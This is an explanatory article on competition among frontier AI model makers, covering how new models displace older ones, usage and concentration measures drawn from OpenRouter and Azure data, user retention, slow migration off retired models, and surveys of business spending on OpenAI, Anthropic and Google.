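# Incumbents and successors among frontier AI models: when newer models displace established ones, and what follows

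## What it means for a model to be displaced or entrenched

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Nearly all widely used frontier models are large language models, which take in text (and often images) and produce text or computer code. A handful of companies build most of them. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind the ChatGPT app, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, xAI makes Grok, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek are close behind. Every new version is a possible successor to a model people already use. Users sometimes switch within days, but they sometimes keep their current model even when a better or cheaper one is available. Their choices affect how hard the companies race one another, what happens to older models, and whether several leading developers can coexist.

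### How companies sell models, and how often new ones appear

Most individuals use models through a chat app, either free or for a monthly subscription, and the company that runs the app decides which models it offers. Programmers and businesses more often use an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to a model. They pay by the token, a unit of about three quarters of an English word. Sellers set one price per million tokens for the text a customer sends and usually a higher one for the text the model writes. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a study of API use, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), economists at MIT, Boston University and Microsoft, report that the median ratio of the second price to the first is three.

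Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so any firm with enough chips can host the model and sell access to it. Fourteen open-weight models each had at least ten hosts in late 2025. A closed model is available only from the company that made it or from a cloud firm under contract with that company. This difference matters most at the end of a model's life. When a company withdraws a closed model, its remaining users have to move to another one, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from people who already have a copy.

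Much of the public evidence on which models people use comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through a single API and publishes how many tokens each one processes. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that its data cover just under 1 per cent of the market for running language models. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many of them at young companies, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent use. Because these customers can switch models with little technical effort, the data probably overstate how readily other users switch.

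New versions come quickly. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. By 22 September 2026, Anthropic had released eight that year, OpenAI six, and ten Chinese developers at least 28. In the first week of that September, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models within three days. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), relaying CNBC, reports that managers were spending a good deal of time just comparing prices and abilities, and that the head of one AI startup called "model fatigue" a real problem.

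The programmer Simon Willison says new models are usually incremental, but now and then one makes something work that didn't really work before. His example in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) is coding agents, which became reliable enough for daily use with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The number of releases is therefore a poor guide to how often customers have a strong reason to switch. Many switch anyway. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models on the developer platform Vercel have a half-life of about six weeks.

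### Three levels: the model, the company, the group

An incumbent is displaced when it loses users or spending to a successor. It is entrenched when it keeps its position even though a better or cheaper alternative exists. Both terms are vague until the incumbent is identified.

A model version, a company, or the leading companies as a group can be displaced. A newer model displaces Claude 3.5 Sonnet when users switch to it, no matter who made it. Google or OpenAI displaces Anthropic when Anthropic's customers take their work there. If those customers only move from Anthropic's old model to its new one, that is succession within the company, and Anthropic keeps the customers. Outsiders displace the leading group when they take over most of the use. The group is entrenched when the same few companies keep most of the use despite better or cheaper offers from outsiders, even if their ranking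 within the group changes often.

A model can lose its place while the company that makes it keeps its customers, as happened when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. Demirer and colleagues plotted daily token use on OpenRouter for about 20 days either side of the launch, for the new model and for the most popular models already there: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek Chat V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped at once, "nearly one-for-one" with the uptake of its successor, while use of major rivals such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed.

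Because this is a before-and-after comparison rather than an experiment, it assumes that nothing else disrupted the market in the same days, and that customers moved by choice rather than because the platform was phasing out the old model. A drop that begins on launch day at least makes coincidence unlikely.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic was *entrenched*, because by definition its customers must have passed over a better or cheaper alternative. Google had released Gemini 2.0 Flash on 5 February, which was fast and inexpensive, though short of the frontier. There was arguably no better alternative, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was state of the art at its launch and Anthropic marketed it for coding, the most common use of OpenRouter. Customers may therefore have stayed because it was the best product for their purpose, not because they were stuck. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter tokens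 peaked at 50 per cent in early 2025, before Google's overtook it. The company was thus entrenched in a fairly weak sense, through one change of model.

Displacement can also be partial. Claude 4 Sonnet took tokens from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in much the same way, but a substantial amount of work stayed with the older model even though the two had identical prices. Some customers evidently valued something in Claude 3.7 that the benchmarks (standard tests of ability) did not measure.

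That gap between benchmarks and what customers value makes entrenchment hard to establish at any level, including for closed-model companies as a group. Closed models accounted for roughly 60 to 75 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens for most of 2025, even though open-weight models with the same benchmark scores cost nearly 90 per cent less. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may miss ways in which closed models are better, or that customers may value open-weight models less because of concerns about reputation, privacy or support. Only the second explanation could count as entrenchment, and only to the extent that customers discount open-weight models more than the drawbacks justify.

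### The measures

A model's market share can vary greatly depending on what is counted. Tokens are the easiest thing to count, but they don't measure customers or revenue. One busy program can use more tokens than thousands of people chatting. Prices also vary. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, found prices from 2.5 cents to $45 per million tokens, and a token share counts the cheapest and most expensive tokens equally. Large customers also tend to pay less per token than small ones, as Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* explains. Anthropic has 50 per cent of OpenRouter tokens, but *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) gives ChatGPT around 79 per cent of the market and Claude under 1 per cent.

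Market share also depends on which products are counted as one market. In Lisk's preferred estimate, a change in one product's price affects demand for other products of the same kind (open-weight or proprietary) about 15 times as strongly as demand for products of the other kind. If that holds more widely, a share of "all AI use" combines two sets of products that compete only weakly with each other.

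The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, condenses all the shares into one number for concentration. One squares each share in per cent and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index sums the squares of market shares, so large shares count most. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. On OpenRouter in 2025, the index was close to 8,000 for translation, about the same as for a market that two firms split 89 to 11 per cent. It was between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing. It was clearly lower for all uses together, because different models lead in different kinds of work. The index can be calculated for models or companies, and it stays the same if two of them swap shares.

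Two other measures do track who leads. Turnover of the top ten compares the use of the ten most used models at one date with the use of the same ten at another. The ten that led OpenRouter in December 2025 had no use in February 2025 because none of them had been released. Time spent in first place is the number of days or months that a model or a company leads. This measure needs to specify whether the lead is in use or on benchmarks, since different models often lead in each. In December 2025, nine tenths of OpenRouter's tokens went through models scoring about 0.6 or less on a benchmark index whose best model scored above 0.7.

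None of these measures shows where a new model's use came from. For that there is the diversion ratio:

diversion ratio = fall in the old model's use ÷ rise in the new model's use

The ratio is the old model's loss in use divided by the new model's gain. If a new model gains 100 units a day while an old one loses 90, the ratio is 0.9, and the other 10 units came from other models or from work that nobody had given to a model before. The ratio was close to 1 for the pair Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and close to 0 for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No leading model visibly lost use to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and total use grew in step with Flash's own. Fradkin's earlier *Demand for LLMs* (2025) also found that some releases take demand from competitors while others bring in new users. It found that a new model's uptake settles within weeks, so a comparison over a few weeks should catch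 most of the shift.

Economists usually define the diversion ratio in terms of a price rise. It is the fraction of customers leaving a product because of the rise who switch to a particular substitute. Conlon and Mortimer (2021) use this definition in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* and point out that the calculation works equally well for a price cut. A launch is like a very large price cut, from a price at which nobody buys down to the launch price, so the ratio from a launch estimates the fraction of the new model's users who would go to the old one if the new one were withdrawn. A small price rise moves only the customers who were nearly indifferent, while removing a product moves all of its customers. Using car sales data, Conlon and Mortimer found that the two approaches differed by around 30 per cent on how many buyers would end up with none of the cars in the data. There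 is therefore no single correct diversion ratio, and one taken from a launch need not predict the effect of a price rise.

### A worked example

Suppose that three models, A, B and C, share a market of 100 units of use, and that the market then grows to 300.

| | Use before | Use after | Change in use | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 90 | +80% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 30 | 135 | +350% | 30% | 45% |
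| C | 20 | 75 | +275% | 20% | 25% |
| Total | 100 | 300 | +200% | HHI 3,800 | HHI 3,550 |

A has lost first place and 20 percentage points of share, but it handles 80 per cent more work than before. The HHI has fallen from 3,800 (50² + 30² + 20²) to 3,550 (30² + 45² + 25²). Concentration has barely changed because a leader with 45 per cent has replaced one with 50. Evidence of lost share, lost users or a less concentrated market does not establish either of the other two.

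A falling share, on its own, is weak evidence that users left a model, because the whole market may be growing. By Lisk's count, weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 3.23 to 9.89 trillion tokens in the six months to February 2026, while the number of active models went from 31 to 51. Cohen and colleagues report that every major launch they tracked coincided with growth of the whole market, and that Claude's user base grew when OpenAI released a model and ChatGPT's grew when Anthropic did. This doesn't show that one company's launch sends users to the other, since general growth could have lifted both.

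Growth of this size also makes a simple diversion ratio meaningless. A's use rose by 40 units while B's rose by 105, so the formula gives −40 ÷ 105, or about −0.4, but the share of B's users who came from A can't be negative. The calculation needs an estimate of what A's use would have been if B had not pulled ahead. If A would have kept pace with the market and reached 150, it is 60 units short, but if it would have stayed at 50, it has lost nothing. The 20-day windows in the Claude comparison keep this problem small, because a market seldom grows much in 20 days.

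The interpretation also depends on who owns the models. Suppose one company owns both A and B. Its older model has still dropped from 50 to 30 per cent of the market, but the company's share has fallen only from 80 to 75 per cent, and use of its models has risen from 80 units to 225. The HHI calculated from company shares falls from 6,800 to 6,250. Both figures are well above those calculated from model shares, even though the underlying use is the same.

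## What happens to older models when a new one is released

Newer models usually displace older ones within months. The ten models that led OpenRouter in December 2025, none of which was available in February, processed about 60 per cent of its tokens. Demirer and colleagues found that the same ten had about 20 per cent in August and 30 per cent in September. Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of the most used models early in the year but had a negligible share by the end.

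The leading company changed too. Google overtook Anthropic and reached just over 40 per cent of tokens by the middle of the year, and xAI then took the lead with Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model released in late August. Throughout, the largest company had between 25 and 50 per cent of tokens and the second-largest between 15 and 30, so each new leader took over a share of about the same size. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* reports that use kept shifting in 2026, at least among American business customers.

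Falling shares partly reflect market growth. Fradkin, in *Demand for LLMs*, counted about 50 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter in January 2025 and over 250 billion in April. A model whose use stayed constant over that period would have lost about four fifths of its share. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that closed models from the leading American labs processed 0.34 trillion tokens a week on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1. Their use later reached 13.2 trillion tokens a week, but their share fell because use of other models grew faster.

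### Where the figures come from

*AI Premium*, by Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, estimates that OpenRouter handles about 2 per cent of the tokens that models process worldwide each month, roughly twice Nagle and Yue's earlier estimate. OpenRouter's data favour developers who can switch models easily, and they leave out people who use ChatGPT or another company's own app, as well as some popular coding tools, such as Cursor. Promotions also distort the counts. xAI's coding model had a very large token count partly because it was free in Roo Code, a popular coding app.

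Demirer and colleagues therefore added a second source, the records of Microsoft's cloud service Azure, which show how much each firm used each model on each day from July 2023 to June 2025. Azure's customers are probably larger and more established than OpenRouter's. Almost all the widely used models on Azure in those years came from OpenAI, and Azure did not offer Anthropic's models, so the records are good evidence of how firms move from one OpenAI model to the next but poor evidence of how they switch between AI developers. The version of the study published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026 uses only OpenRouter data, so the only source for the Azure findings is the working paper of December 2025.

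### Most firms try several models and rely on one

The share of firms on Azure that used more than one model in a given month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to about half two years later. Most of the firms using several models put over 90 per cent of their use on one, though a substantial minority gave a second model at least 15 per cent. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as firms experimenting with other models while doing nearly all their work on one.

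The Azure figures probably overstate multi-homing, the economists' term for using several suppliers at the same time. Two OpenAI models count as two models, though they come from one supplier. A firm that switched from GPT-4 to GPT-4o mid-month would also count as using both. So the rise from a quarter to a half may partly reflect firms switching from an old model to its successor.

Usage within individual apps on OpenRouter looks more mixed. In April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model in two coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second, and DeepSeek's models and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet still had substantial use. Fradkin takes this as evidence of multi-homing. It is also compatible with the Azure finding, because these apps let users pick a model, and an app's mix can come from thousands of users who each stick to one.

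Much of the work never goes to the newest models. The best model on the benchmark index scored above 0.7, but the models people used for programming averaged 0.51, and the averages for science, trivia and translation were 0.47, 0.37 and 0.32. Use did shift towards better models over the year, though it stayed some way behind the best. The median token went to a model scoring 0.30 at the start of the year and 0.44 at the end.

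How quickly users move to a new model depends on the work. In programming, each new Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.7, 4 and 4.5) became the most used model almost as soon as it came out. In trivia and marketing, the most used model at the end of 2025 was still an older Gemini, months after Google had released the 2.5 series. Customers who upgrade quickly don't always pay more. Legal users took up new models quickly while paying an average of only 16 cents per million input tokens, about the same as translators.

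### Which releases take users from older models

Fradkin compared the periods before and after three model releases in early 2025. Demirer and colleagues later extended the comparison to six releases on OpenRouter and added the arrival of GPT-4o on Azure in May 2024.

| New model | What it offered | Use of older models afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (on Azure) | Clear improvement on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Share of firms using the two leading models fell steeply at once |
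| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Frontier model, strong at coding | Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost one-for-one; rivals barely moved |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Frontier model at its predecessor's price | Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell at once but kept substantial use |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Frontier model, cheaper than Claude | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 stopped growing |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash | Fast and cheap, below the frontier | Little or no visible loss |
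| Grok Code Fast 1 | Fast, cheap coding model, free in some apps | No visible change |

The sharp drops all came when a company improved on a model its customers already had. The GPT-4o case adds to the two Claude cases because it involved different customers. Use of the older models on Azure had been fairly flat before GPT-4o launched and fell steeply right after, so quick succession is not limited to the young firms on OpenRouter. However, Azure's customers had few alternatives to OpenAI's models.

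The Flash releases are more surprising. Fradkin compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with the fast or cheap models it seemed most likely to replace: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and two versions of Llama. None of them lost use when Gemini 2.0 Flash was released, and within weeks it had overtaken them all. The simplest explanation is that a fast model at a low price made new uses worthwhile. But the method can't distinguish new uses of AI from existing uses that moved to OpenRouter. Fradkin assumes that a release doesn't draw people to the platform, so a developer who switched from buying directly from Google to buying through OpenRouter would be counted as market growth.

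Gemini 2.5 Pro falls in between. Use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 levelled off as Gemini's grew, but no older model's use dropped on the day Gemini came out. Because the market was expanding quickly, the two models that levelled off lost market share. It is impossible to tell from the graph how much of that share went to Gemini, because that depends on how fast the other two would otherwise have grown.

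Within a week of its release, Grok Code Fast 1 had a huge share of OpenRouter's tokens, and the shares of Google and Anthropic fell accordingly. But their total use did not visibly fall, and use of Claude 4 Sonnet, perhaps the leading coding model at the time, continued on its earlier trend.

### Why customers stayed with a dearer model that scored lower

In April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4 per cent on Aider's polyglot benchmark, a test of coding in several programming languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 per cent. Yet demand for Claude held up, and Gemini remained less used. Fradkin treats this as the central puzzle of the market, because switching between them on OpenRouter takes very little effort.

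Economists distinguish two ways in which products can differ. Products are vertically differentiated when everyone agrees on which is better, as with a faster and a slower version of the same chip. They are horizontally differentiated when customers would disagree even at equal prices, as with tea and coffee. A standard way to write this gives the value of model *j* to customer *i*:

value = θᵢqⱼ − pⱼ + εᵢⱼ

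Here *q* is the quality that everyone agrees on, *p* is the price, and θ is how much the customer would pay for one more point of quality. The last term, ε, covers everything else that makes this model suit this customer. Using the benchmark score for *q* and the input price for *p*, Gemini leads Claude by 12.5θ + 1.75 before ε is added, which is positive for every customer who cares about quality. If vertical differences were the only kind, nobody would have bought Claude. Each customer who did must have had some other reason to prefer it, worth at least as much as Gemini's lead.

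Customers may have stayed with Claude because it was better at coding in ways the test missed, which programmers often call a model's "vibes", because the coding apps worked more smoothly with it, or out of habit or attachment to the brand. Only habit and brand attachment would make Anthropic entrenched in the strict sense, and the usage data can't separate them from a real difference in quality.

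The case is also weaker than the raw numbers suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a "thinking" model, which writes extra text before it answers, while the Claude score comes from a run without its thinking mode. Customers pay for that extra text, so the input price overstates how much they would save by switching. More importantly, Google at first offered only a free trial version with a cap on use, so some customers who wanted to switch couldn't yet. Fradkin's data end on 11 April, shortly after the unrestricted version appeared. Use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet later levelled off, which suggests that some of these customers did switch, or at least that new customers chose Gemini. It fell sharply only when Claude 4 Sonnet came out in May.

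Horizontal differentiation remains the best explanation of the wider pattern, because people use different companies' models for different things. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter's internal records. Programming and technology made up over 80 per cent of Claude's use, while roleplay and casual conversation often accounted for more than two thirds of the use of DeepSeek's models. A new Claude model is an upgrade for programmers who already use Claude, but it may hardly be an alternative for someone who writes interactive fiction with DeepSeek.

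This also explains how a company can keep its customers without always having the best model. The technical lead changes several times a year, but the release studies did not find companies repeatedly losing all their customers and winning them back, as would happen if they depended on vertical quality alone.

### Early users who stay

Because OpenRouter records usage by account, Aubakirova and colleagues could check whether the same people kept using a model, which token counts don't show. They grouped users by the month they first tried a given model and counted how many used it again in each later month. Users who skipped a month and then came back counted as retained again.

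Most groups of users shrank quickly. About 40 per cent of the people who first used Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using that model in the fifth month. Most had left by then, but the share who stayed was far higher than among people who started later. The lead author's essay, *The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect* (Aubakirova, 2025), gives slightly different figures of almost 35 per cent for Gemini in month five and roughly 40 per cent for Claude in month four.

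Aubakirova and colleagues' explanation is that each new frontier model makes some job possible for the first time. Developers who have been waiting for that build their software around the model and stop looking for alternatives. Those who arrive later are mostly trying things out, or have already solved their problem elsewhere. In support, Aubakirova and colleagues point to Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, which could do little that existing models couldn't and lost their early users as quickly as their late ones.

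A simpler explanation is that people who try a model in its first month are keener, or have more serious work for it, and would stay longer with any product. The Flash and Maverick results count against the simplest version of this, since those models' first users should have been keen too. The results don't rule out the possibility that frontier models attract serious users at launch and cheap ones don't. GPT-4o mini fits neither explanation well. It was small, inexpensive and well short of the frontier, but its July 2024 launch group was the most striking example of loyalty in the study.

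Timing may account for some of the difference. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, so people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May had the whole summer before its successor arrived, while those who started in September had only weeks. The two groups therefore faced different competition at the same length of time after starting. For Gemini, Google had also offered trial versions since March, so the people who "started" in June probably included many who had tested the model for months and already knew they wanted it.

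The retention measure also treats one request a month the same as a million. A developer could move nearly all their work to a newer model, leave one small program running on the old one, and still count as retained. The curves therefore don't rule out a steep fall in token use.

Some groups of DeepSeek users also shrank and then grew again. For example, the group that first used R1 in April 2025 recovered around the third month. Aubakirova and colleagues call this a "boomerang effect" and suggest that users tried the alternatives and came back. That's possible, but people with occasional projects would produce the same pattern. The authors also have an interest in the subject, since several work at OpenRouter and the lead author works at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. Their essay presents loyal early users as something for founders and investors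 to look for. None of this makes the retention figures wrong, but testing the interpretation would require comparing similar users who adopted at different times, and nobody has published such a comparison.

### Old and new versions side by side

The clearest evidence that old versions stay in use comes from outside OpenRouter. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined requests to open-weight models through AI Ping, a Chinese service that routes each request to one of many hosts. In the last quarter of 2025, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, counted as one entry, ranked first with 32 per cent of requests among the models shown. The newer V3.2 came second with about 25 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was still in steady use although several later Qwen models were available, and the newer Qwen3-32B had not replaced QwQ-32B.

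Li and colleagues think the likely reason is the work that customers have already done. A firm that has adjusted its instructions to a model, tested the results and worked out the costs has a system that runs reliably, and another model's better benchmark score doesn't change that. They call this explanation plausible but not shown, because their data are a snapshot and establishing inertia would require following the same customers across a release. A total for the whole quarter also favours older models, since DeepSeek released the final version of V3.2 only in December. Li and colleagues work for the company that runs AI Ping, which sells the kind of routing that the paper finds useful.

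An open-weight model can also fall out of use while still available to everyone. Meta's Llama models had 37.4 per cent of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025 and none by August, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026). DeepSeek's V3 and R1 peaked at 75.6 per cent in June and still had 31.1 per cent the following January, about a year after R1 came out. Nobody had withdrawn Llama, but Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, disappointed many developers, and Chinese companies offered better models. DeepSeek kept releasing improved versions, some of them under the V3 name, so part of its lasting share came from updates rather than the original models.

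### When the loss is fast and when it is slow

An old model loses its users fastest when its own company offers a better one for the same work at the same price. Pricing explains much of this. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models mostly keep their launch price for life and that a successor tends to arrive at a similar price, so a customer saves nothing by staying with the old version. Hosts of open-weight models compete on price. Weighted by use, their prices changed in 10.5 per cent of weekly observations, against 0.9 per cent for closed models. An ageing open-weight model can therefore get cheaper, which gives cost-conscious customers a reason to keep it.

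Older models lose users more slowly where customers need results that stay comparable over time. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 models through about 108,000 scientific papers, using a language model to separate papers that used a model in their research from those that only mentioned it. Use typically rose, peaked and declined. The peak came after four years for models released in 2019 and after a year and a half for those released in 2023. By comparison, Cawley put the half-life of a model on the developer platform Vercel at six weeks. Because papers appear months after the research they report, actual use must peak somewhat earlier than citations do.

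The cycle is getting shorter even in science. With each later year of release, models took 27 per cent less time to reach peak use and spent 23 per cent less time above half that peak. The year of release mattered far more than a model's size or whether its weights were open. These figures may overstate the trend, because Trišović had to leave out models whose use was still rising at the end of 2025, which removed the recent models that last longest. The trend remained, though slightly weaker, when she required a longer period of observation for every model.

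Programs that nobody is watching are the slowest to switch to a new model. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the public code site GitHub for changes that replaced models OpenAI, Anthropic or Google have shut down. An estimated 82 per cent of the changes came after the shutdown date, typically by more than a month. In 94 per cent of cases, developers had written the model's name directly into the program, so it would keep requesting the old model until somebody edited the code. Some of these programs may have been idle, since 45 per cent of the late changes mention no failure.

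Those figures cover only customers who moved late, because Kim excluded any change made more than 30 days before the company announced the shutdown. This left out customers who had moved to a better model as soon as it appeared. The two kinds of evidence are therefore consistent. Many users leave within days of a good successor's release, and others stay until a shutdown forces them to move. Few of those forced to move went to a rival. Where developers named the replacement, only 8 per cent had switched to another company, while a further 16 per cent had added a second company's model and kept using the first company's.

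## How secure the leading companies' market shares are

Customers who stop using a model usually switch to another from the same company, but the companies' market shares have changed a lot since 2023. By one widely quoted estimate, OpenAI's share of business spending on APIs nearly halved in two years while Anthropic's more than tripled. In a survey published seven weeks later, OpenAI still had more than half of large firms' spending. Both figures can be roughly right because they cover different customers.

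### What businesses spend

The first estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that owns part of Anthropic and publishes a yearly report on business use of AI. Its *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) put Anthropic's share of business spending on language-model APIs at 40 per cent and OpenAI's at 27 per cent. The next edition, *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026), came out on 3 November 2026. Menlo's series below combines both editions with a 2024 figure quoted by Willison (2024) and a mid-2025 update from The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025).

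| Share of business API spending | 2023 | 2024 | Mid-2025 | Late 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 34% | 25% | 27% | 31% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 24% | 32% | 40% | 55% |
| Google | 7% | – | 20% | 21% | 9% |

OpenAI's share stopped falling in mid-2025 and has since risen by six points, so the usual summary that it is losing ground to Anthropic fits only the first half of this series. In the latest year, OpenAI and Anthropic both gained share, while Google lost 12 points and the smaller suppliers together lost seven.

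These shares are estimates of spending based on reported use. In November 2025 Menlo asked 495 American decision-makers what share of their AI work ran on each model, weighted the answers by the size of each company's applications, and compared the result with published revenue. For the 2026 edition, the polling firm Morning Consult questioned nearly 400 people in September, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). These respondents together control more than $4 billion of AI spending, according to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026). That is about 2 per cent of the $176.8 billion a year that Menlo estimates businesses now spend on using AI, so the results depend heavily on the weighting, which is chosen by Menlo, an investor in Anthropic.

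The rival estimate comes from Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 senior executives at some of the world's largest companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*. OpenAI took about 56 per cent of these firms' spending on models. Seventy-eight per cent of the firms used OpenAI's models in live products or operations, and 44 per cent used Anthropic's. The executives expected OpenAI's share of spending to fall only to 53 per cent in 2026, with Anthropic and Google at 18 per cent each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*.

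Each investor's survey favours the company it invested in, but the surveys sampled different kinds of companies, so their results would differ even if both investors were scrupulous. Every company in the Andreessen Horowitz survey had revenue of at least $500 million, and over half had more than 10,000 employees. That survey left out startups that make coding tools, which are heavy buyers of Claude, while Menlo's weighting included startups' applications. Wang and colleagues disclose Andreessen Horowitz's stake in OpenAI and say that their respondents were not a random sample.

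As a check, Wang and colleagues cite the research firm Yipit, which found that some 85 per cent of a panel of about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies used OpenAI and nearly 55 per cent used Anthropic. This supports their adoption figures but is only weak evidence for the 56 per cent share of spending, since a firm can use both suppliers and spend most of its money with one.

### How many businesses pay

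Payment records do not depend on what executives remember or prefer to say. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, counts how many of its American business customers pay each AI company each month. Ramp has less obvious reason than an investor to favour one of these companies. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* reports that 44.8 per cent of these customers paid Anthropic and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI in October 2026 (Kharazian, 2026). SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, was paid by 6.3 per cent, up from 4.1 per cent in September. Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, expects SpaceXAI to join Anthropic and OpenAI in a three-way race.

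Many of these businesses pay more than one AI company. Of Ramp's businesses, 56.8 per cent paid for any AI, but the shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4 per cent. At least 28.6 per cent must therefore have paid both, which is at least 70 per cent of OpenAI's paying customers. Anthropic could overtake OpenAI on this measure without taking any customers away from it.

*Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, reports that OpenAI's adoption rate among businesses rose through most of 2025 and has been level since, while Anthropic's rose sharply in early 2026. OpenAI may still have lost customers if new ones replaced them, but a level rate rules out a large net loss.

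Ramp's customers are not typical American businesses. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the 55.9 per cent of them that paid for AI in September with the 19.8 per cent of businesses that were using it in a representative Census Bureau survey in the spring. The two figures measure different things, since a firm can pay for a tool that nobody uses or use a free one, but that alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Ramp's data also leave out large companies that manage their spending through other software. Many of those buy models on negotiated contracts or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, as Marshall (2026) notes in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*.

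A payment doesn't show how much a business relies on a supplier either. Marshall used an August 2026 VentureBeat survey of 169 qualifying organisations to compare platforms for building agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). Of the 75 organisations that used OpenAI's platform, 69 per cent called it their main one, compared with 38 per cent of the 45 that used Anthropic's. If that held generally, OpenAI's customers would be more deeply committed than Anthropic's. However, the survey is weak evidence about the market, because its leader was Microsoft in the spring, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August, and the mix of respondents changed each time.

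### A few customers supply most of the revenue

Adoption and spending figures differ because a small share of businesses does most of the spending. The top 1 per cent of businesses in Ramp's data supply about 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from all the businesses in it. The typical firm in that top 1 per cent spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 at the median firm. Kharazian describes the heavy spenders as largely venture-backed startups in technology, finance and technical services.

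YipitData estimates that the top 1 per cent of Anthropic's customers brought in 46 per cent of its revenue in August 2026, up from 25 per cent a year earlier, according to 华尔街见闻's *AI交易裂缝扩大* (2026). Two unnamed customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, according to its prospectus.

A company's revenue is much less secure than its customer count makes it look. Suppose 1,000 businesses buy from a company and ten of them supply 80 per cent of its revenue in equal parts. If two of the ten leave, the company loses 16 per cent of its revenue but only 0.2 per cent of its customers. The loss would barely change Ramp's adoption rate. A survey of 400 people could easily miss it, or exaggerate it if the survey happened to reach both of the customers that left.

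Companies can also keep customers by charging them less. 华尔街见闻 reports that an index of what Anthropic's customers actually pay per million tokens fell from over $1.70 in mid-September to $0.83 in October. The equivalent for OpenAI, which had cut the prices of two models by up to 80 per cent in July, was $0.45. Some of the fall in Anthropic's index may come from customers choosing smaller models, but a company that has to halve its price to keep its customers does not have a secure market share.

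The companies' accounts are a useful check on the surveys. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion, up about 47 per cent on the previous quarter, as 孙 (2026) reports in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*. OpenAI's was $10 billion, up nearly 50 per cent, and only about half of it came from businesses. 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) points out that Anthropic counts everything cloud partners sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some of those channels. Even so, Anthropic's total is more than three times OpenAI's reported business revenue. Some of that total comes from consumers, but probably not enough to account for the gap, so Anthropic's lead in business revenue looks real.

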